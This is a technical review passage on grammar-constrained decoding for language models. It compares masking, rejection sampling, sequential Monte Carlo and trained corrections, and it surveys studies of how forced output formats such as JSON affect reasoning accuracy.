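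A better estimate of whether the continuation will satisfy the rule reduces the number of particles needed. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, to imitate the language model. When a finite automaton describes the rule, they can compute the exact probability that the simpler model's continuation will satisfy it, and they use this probability to guide the choice of tokens. With 16 particles on JSON function calls, this raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%, close to the result of rejection sampling. But generation took 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the simpler model.

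In the same experiments, 95.4% of the JSON outputs were valid with ordinary masks, 16 particles and a limit of 128 tokens. All of the outputs were valid with masks that also take into account the number of tokens remaining.

### Moving the correction into training

In *The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues trained a small program called SHIM to estimate future validity from the lexer state, the parser state and the candidate token. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 outputs without a mask and labelled each valid or invalid. The simplest version of SHIM that used all of these inputs had a lower KL divergence than masking on 12 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar.

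SHIM can learn only if the model sometimes produces valid output unaided. If one output in ten million is valid, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no valid example. The evaluation has a similar limit, because it estimates the conditional distribution from the valid outputs among 1,000 samples.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. For each training input, the model generates three outputs under the mask, and a search for high-probability outputs adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. The score combines the output's probability given the input with how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output. Training then makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely.

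GrammarRL is designed to produce useful outputs rather than reproduce the conditional distribution. It raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 0.34 to 0.57 on translating English into written sign-language glosses, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. In a smaller comparison on the same task, GrammarRL scored 0.55 and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored 0.24. That version of sequential Monte Carlo also used task-specific checks, so its low score may not come from the conditional distribution. A method that reweights complete outputs did better than GrammarRL on classifying scientific abstracts.

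With all of these methods, every finished output is valid, because each method either masks forbidden tokens or rejects invalid outputs. They differ in how often each valid output appears:

| Method | Match to the conditional distribution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Distorted | Very little |
| Rejection sampling from the original model | Exact | Many attempts when valid outputs are rare |
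| ASAp | Exact only in the limit of many samples | Repeated runs on one prompt |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact only in the limit of many particles | One run per particle |
| GUARD | Approximate | Training, then repeated attempts |
| SHIM | Approximate | Sample outputs and training for each grammar |
| GrammarRL | Not the aim | Retraining for each grammar |

### When the distortion matters in use

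A developer who needs one correct function call may not care how often the model would have chosen each alternative. These frequencies matter more to someone who samples many outputs to build a varied set of software tests, or who treats the share of outputs that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in it.

A useful study would compare masking with rejection sampling on real requests of both kinds. It should compare how often each answer occurs rather than each exact string, because two JSON objects that differ only in spacing mean the same thing. It should also group requests by how often the model produces valid output unaided. When valid outputs are extremely rare, rejection sampling is impractical, and the conditional distribution may be a poor guide to what the user wants because it reflects a tiny and unusual part of the model's behaviour.

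Developers could also look for distortion in their existing systems. For each output, let W be the product, over all steps, of the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed. Without distortion, the output would be W/Z times as likely as it is under masking, where Z is again the share of outputs that would be valid without a mask. If generation always finishes, Z is also the average of W over masked outputs. Similar values of W across many outputs therefore suggest little distortion, and widely different values indicate a lot. In the example, W is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The log has to be long enough to include the outputs that masking makes rare, because a log of ten outputs would contain only A's about a third of the time, and every W in it would then be the same.

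## What forced formats cost in accuracy

Masking changes how often a model gives each valid answer, so it could also change how often the answer is right. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made language models worse at reasoning, and researchers have argued about the cause since.

### The 2024 claim and the reply

Tam and colleagues tested five models on reasoning and classification. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and tracking shuffled objects. The models used a provider's JSON mode, followed written instructions to use a format, or answered in plain text that a second step converted to the format. JSON mode usually did worst on reasoning and plain text did best, but on classification JSON mode often matched or beat plain text, perhaps because it narrowed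 the choice of answers.

Some results suggested causes other than the mask. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always gave its answer to Last Letter before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. Large losses also occurred without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON, but 23% when it also specified the fields. The paper reports parsing errors in 60% of that model's JSON responses to GSM8K, so much of the drop may be due to unreadable output rather than bad arithmetic.

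Later that year, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* for .txt, the company that develops Outlines. One of Tam and colleagues' JSON prompts had told the model to use a tool without naming one, and never mentioned JSON. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The parsing method also affected the scores. The same recorded plain-text answers to Last Letter scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% when a second model parsed them, as in Tam and colleagues' study, and 61% with a looser pattern.

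The company has a commercial interest in the result, but others also found faults in the original study. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, noticed that one of its prompts listed seven options but told the model to choose one of four. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, called the rebuttal compelling but still found that structured output can reduce performance.

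### Three possible causes

Switching from free text to enforced JSON can change three things at once. The prompt asks for a format, which may alter how the model writes. The mask removes tokens the model could otherwise have chosen. The format may also leave less room for reasoning before the answer.

Comparing free text, JSON that the prompt requests, and JSON that a mask enforces under the same prompt separates the effect of the request from that of the mask. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, made this comparison on 200 GSM8K questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9% with free text, 80.5% with requested JSON and 55.2% with enforced JSON, so the request lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the mask lowered it by another 25.3.

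A format that leaves no room for reasoning can lower accuracy even without a mask. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths collection. The model scored 56% in free text and 59% in JSON with one field for reasoning, but only 17% in JSON with only an answer field.

### Why a model needs room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of loss. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can do only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence. If a grammar allows only a finite set of answers, the number of passes also has a fixed limit, however large the input is. The whole computation then fits in a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that compare a count of their inputs with a threshold. Complexity theorists call the class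 of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another is probably outside this class. If it is, no transformer restricted to "yes" or "no" can answer correctly for graphs of every size. A transformer that writes intermediate steps can, because each token adds another pass through the model. The CRANE paper also proves that a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer" restores this ability while still restricting the answer.

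The argument applies equally to a model that obeys a request for a one-word answer, so it is not specific to the mask. It does not apply to a JSON object with a free-text reasoning field, because the set of possible outputs is infinite, so any loss of accuracy in such a format needs another explanation.

### What the request costs

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. They compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats for the reasoning tasks included a section for reasoning.

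For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was present even without the mask. Masks raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy.

Asking for a structured format may reduce accuracy partly by changing how much the model reasons. Structured answers were shorter than free-text answers to the same questions in 71% of cases, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, in either direction.

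Asking for LaTeX also lowered five models' scores for writing quality by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before judging the text barely changed the scores.

On the reasoning tasks, three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when asked for the format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

Fan argues that the cost depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. The experiments used no grammar masks. They compared a short prompt for free reasoning with a long one that asked for a JSON object with many fields. A third prompt asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions. These are the accuracies on the hard maths problems:

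| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's 36-point loss came from the length limit. About half of its JSON responses reached the cap of 2,048 tokens, and raising the cap to 8,192 lifted its score to 84.0%, which left a gap of 4.7 points. GPT-4o-mini never reached the cap, and a higher one raised its score by only two points, so the limit doesn't explain its loss. On the much easier GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

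The evidence for the strongest models is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, but this net loss of seven problems could be chance (p = 0.092). It is also uncertain whether Sonnet is unaffected. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable.

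### What the mask adds

Verma's results put most of the blame on the mask. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request improved accuracy for two of the models, while the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma treats the gpt-oss figure as less reliable because it varied more. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy was 27%, compared with its usual 92% or so, because its reasoning mode was on and it hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Verma turned the mode off and repeated the test.

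Masks could also severely reduce accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.4 nano lost about three points on competition maths when the prompt requested XML, and 59 points when a mask enforced it. With the mask, the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working out the answer. GPT-5 nano lost less than two points under the same kind of mask. The researchers suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

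Very small models had trouble even with JSON. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple tasks in arithmetic, logic, text and object tracking, in a suite of 15,000 outputs. When the models were only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were correct. A mask that allowed only an answer object raised validity to 100% but lowered accuracy to 11.0%. One of the three, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, lost 15 percentage points of accuracy.

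In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which a calendar program would accept.

A mask can also forbid something that the task requires. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes agents that call tools by writing special tags. An active JSON grammar makes those tags unreachable, so the agents can't call the tools at all.

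### When an exact mask can do harm

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group as *Thinking Before Constraining*, proves that masking the answer does no harm if the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the mask allows the correct answer. Rescaling never lowers the probability of an allowed token, so the correct answer becomes more likely or stays as likely as before.

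Suppose a model is about to write "42" with probability 0.6, "forty-two" with probability 0.3 and "41" with probability 0.1, and that 42 is correct. A mask that allows only digits raises the probability of "42" to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. This is a gain if the scoring program accepts only digits, but if it also accepts "forty-two", the mask lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to about 0.86.

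The same calculation applies to whole outputs, including their reasoning. With the same prompt and ordinary softmax sampling, an exact mask raises the probability of some finished outputs it allows more than others (the distortion described in the previous section), but it makes none of them less likely. The share of outputs that are both valid and correct therefore can't fall, so accuracy can drop only if the model would otherwise have given correct answers that break the grammar.

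In Ray's results, the small models' accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0% when only valid JSON counts as correct, a drop within the margin of error. But an exact mask alone can't explain the calendar result, because the model's entries were already valid without the mask. Either the prompts or the sampling settings differed, or the mask was stricter than the validity check, for example about spacing or field order.

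If Verma's mask was exact, the argument implies that at least 25 points of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy came from correct answers that broke the grammar when the prompt requested JSON without the mask enforcing it. The model may have written its reasoning outside the JSON object, which the mask would not allow. The drop in accuracy under the mask would then come mainly from losing that reasoning. This is a guess, because Verma's chapter on the experiment doesn't list the schema's fields or report how many of the enforced responses, as a share, hit the token limit.

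### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues found that most of the accuracy loss occurred before any mask was applied, while Verma found that most of it occurred after. Qwen3-8B is the only model that both tested, and the mask lowered its accuracy by similar amounts, 2.1 points on average in Lee and colleagues' study and 1.2 in Verma's. Verma's conclusion is based largely on Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

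In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-8B for a format lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points on average, but in Verma's test doing so raised it by 4.2 points. The difficulty of the problems is a likely reason for the difference. Verma used GSM8K, on which Fan found that asking for JSON had little effect, while Lee and colleagues used harder problems.

The averages in *The Format Tax* also hide some of the mask's effect. For JSON on competition maths, the case closest to Verma's, the six open models lost an average of about 7 points when the prompt only requested the format and about 11 when the mask was added. SmolLM3-3B lost 12 and 23 points respectively.

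In their October experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. But many of those masks covered only the final answer, and some contained information about the answer. For Last Letter, the mask required exactly four letters. When six Qwen models reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answers as plain text, this mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Masking the reasoning itself could still lower accuracy.

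The serving software may also affect the results, although there is little evidence on this. Ray ran the answer-only mask on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Qwen's results were stable across the two, but SmolLM2's differed. The studies also score malformed answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover an answer from output that broke the format, which makes requesting a format without a mask look better than it would be for a program that accepts only valid JSON.

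### Reasoning first, formatting later

If the format interferes with the reasoning, it can be applied afterwards. One way is to call the model twice, first for a free-form answer and then to convert that answer to the required format. Compared with formatting in a single pass, this significantly improved 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but worsened 11 combinations and did not close the gap in writing quality.

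Other methods need only one call. CRANE turns the mask on when the model writes an opening marker, `<<`, and off after the closing one, `>>`. In-Writing, the method from *Thinking Before Constraining*, lets the model write freely until it would otherwise stop, then forces it to add a JSON object with the answer. An earlier version also started forcing JSON when the model wrote an opening brace. This often interrupted the reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K was over 30% lower than with the final version.

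The table compares formatting throughout with reasoning first. Fan's tests used prompts alone, and the others used masks.

| Source | Model and task | Format throughout | Reasoning first | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Haiku 4.5, hard maths | 54.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Fan | GPT-4o-mini, hard maths | 37.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, In-Writing | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 48.9% | 77.9% | 66.2% |
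| Nguyen and colleagues, In-Writing | Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 28.0% | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, CRANE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, symbolic maths | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, CRANE | Llama 3.1 8B, translation into logic | 39.4% | 46.3% | 32.0% |

In Fan's tests, letting the model reason first recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. With In-Writing and CRANE, this approach beat free text, partly because programs could not read some of the free-text answers. In the symbolic maths test, the fully masked model wrote about 27 tokens per answer, compared with 159 under CRANE, so it had almost no room to reason.

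SEVerA, the agent system that resamples invalid outputs instead of masking tokens, scored 66.0% on the symbolic maths benchmark, compared with 44.7% for the best constrained decoding method Banerjee and colleagues tested. But SEVerA also searches for a better agent program and can fine-tune the model, so the difference does not measure how much accuracy is lost to masking.

### What the guarantee still covers

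When the model reasons before answering, the proof by induction starts only when the mask does, so it covers the answer but not the text before it. It also depends on the model reaching the answer. Under CRANE, the mask never starts if the model does not write the opening marker, and 6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs in the symbolic maths test were not valid expressions.

Models with a separate reasoning block raise the same problem. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts the mask at the marker that closes the block, so a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning leaves an empty answer. A model might also skip the block and answer at once, and a mask triggered only by the closing marker would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. To prevent this, the method requires the first token to be either the marker that opens the block or a token that fits the answer format.

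Leaving the reasoning unconstrained does no harm when the required format is JSON, since the receiving program reads only the JSON object. But a model that must not print a password could still print it while reasoning. If anyone can read the reasoning, the mask has to apply from the first token. This mask blocks very little, so it should reduce accuracy much less than a JSON grammar does, although none of these studies measured this.

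### An experiment to separate the causes

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B would be good models for a decisive test, on both GSM8K and competition maths. Each would answer the same questions in four ways:

1. in free text;
2. with a prompt that requests JSON with a reasoning field;
3. with the same prompt and a mask that enforces the JSON;
4. with the same prompt and a looser mask that also allows free text before the object.

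The token limit should be high enough that almost no response reaches it, and the same scoring rule should apply to every condition. With greedy decoding, an exact mask can't change an output that already fits the grammar, because the model's top choice at every step is allowed. The researchers could find the outputs from the second condition that fit the grammar and compare them with the corresponding outputs from the third. If these pairs differ by more than small numerical differences can explain, the mask is stricter than the grammar or the software has a fault.

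If accuracy drops from the free-text level when the prompt requests the format but no mask is applied, that suggests the prompt is the cause. If accuracy drops only under the strict mask and the looser mask restores it, the model needed the space outside the object for reasoning. If the looser mask does not help, it is more likely that the mask pushes the model into text it handles badly, as seems to have happened to GPT-5.4 nano with XML.
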